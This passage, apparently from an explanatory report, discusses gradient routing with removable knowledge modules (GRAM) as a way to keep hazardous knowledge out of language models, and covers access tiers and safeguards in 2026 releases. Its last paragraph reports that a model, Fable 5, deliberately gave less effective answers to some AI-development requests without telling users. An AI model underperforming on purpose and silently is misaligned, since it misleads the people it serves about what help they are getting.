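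*Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually* also raises the possibility that a capable model could work out the missing knowledge itself. This seems more likely for a software exploit, which a model can test on a computer, than for facts about a virus that someone first has to measure in a laboratory.

### Use in released models

No developer appears to have said in 2026 that a released model uses gradient routing or a related method. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic reports using "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". Roland and colleagues expect putting GRAM into production to take significant effort and add complexity that leading developers may prefer to avoid.

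Developers already give different users different levels of access by other means. Anthropic at first limited a powerful model to organizations such as the US government because it could find software vulnerabilities (South China Morning Post, *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public*, 2026). In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that the model redirected restricted cybersecurity and biology requests to a less powerful model and notified the user. With a removable module, those users could keep the stronger model's general ability, and a disguised request that got past the safeguards would reach a model without the hazardous knowledge.

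Fable 5 gave deliberately less effective answers to some requests about AI development, with no notice to the user, which critics objected to. A model with a module switched off would also give worse answers with no notice, unless the developer added one.
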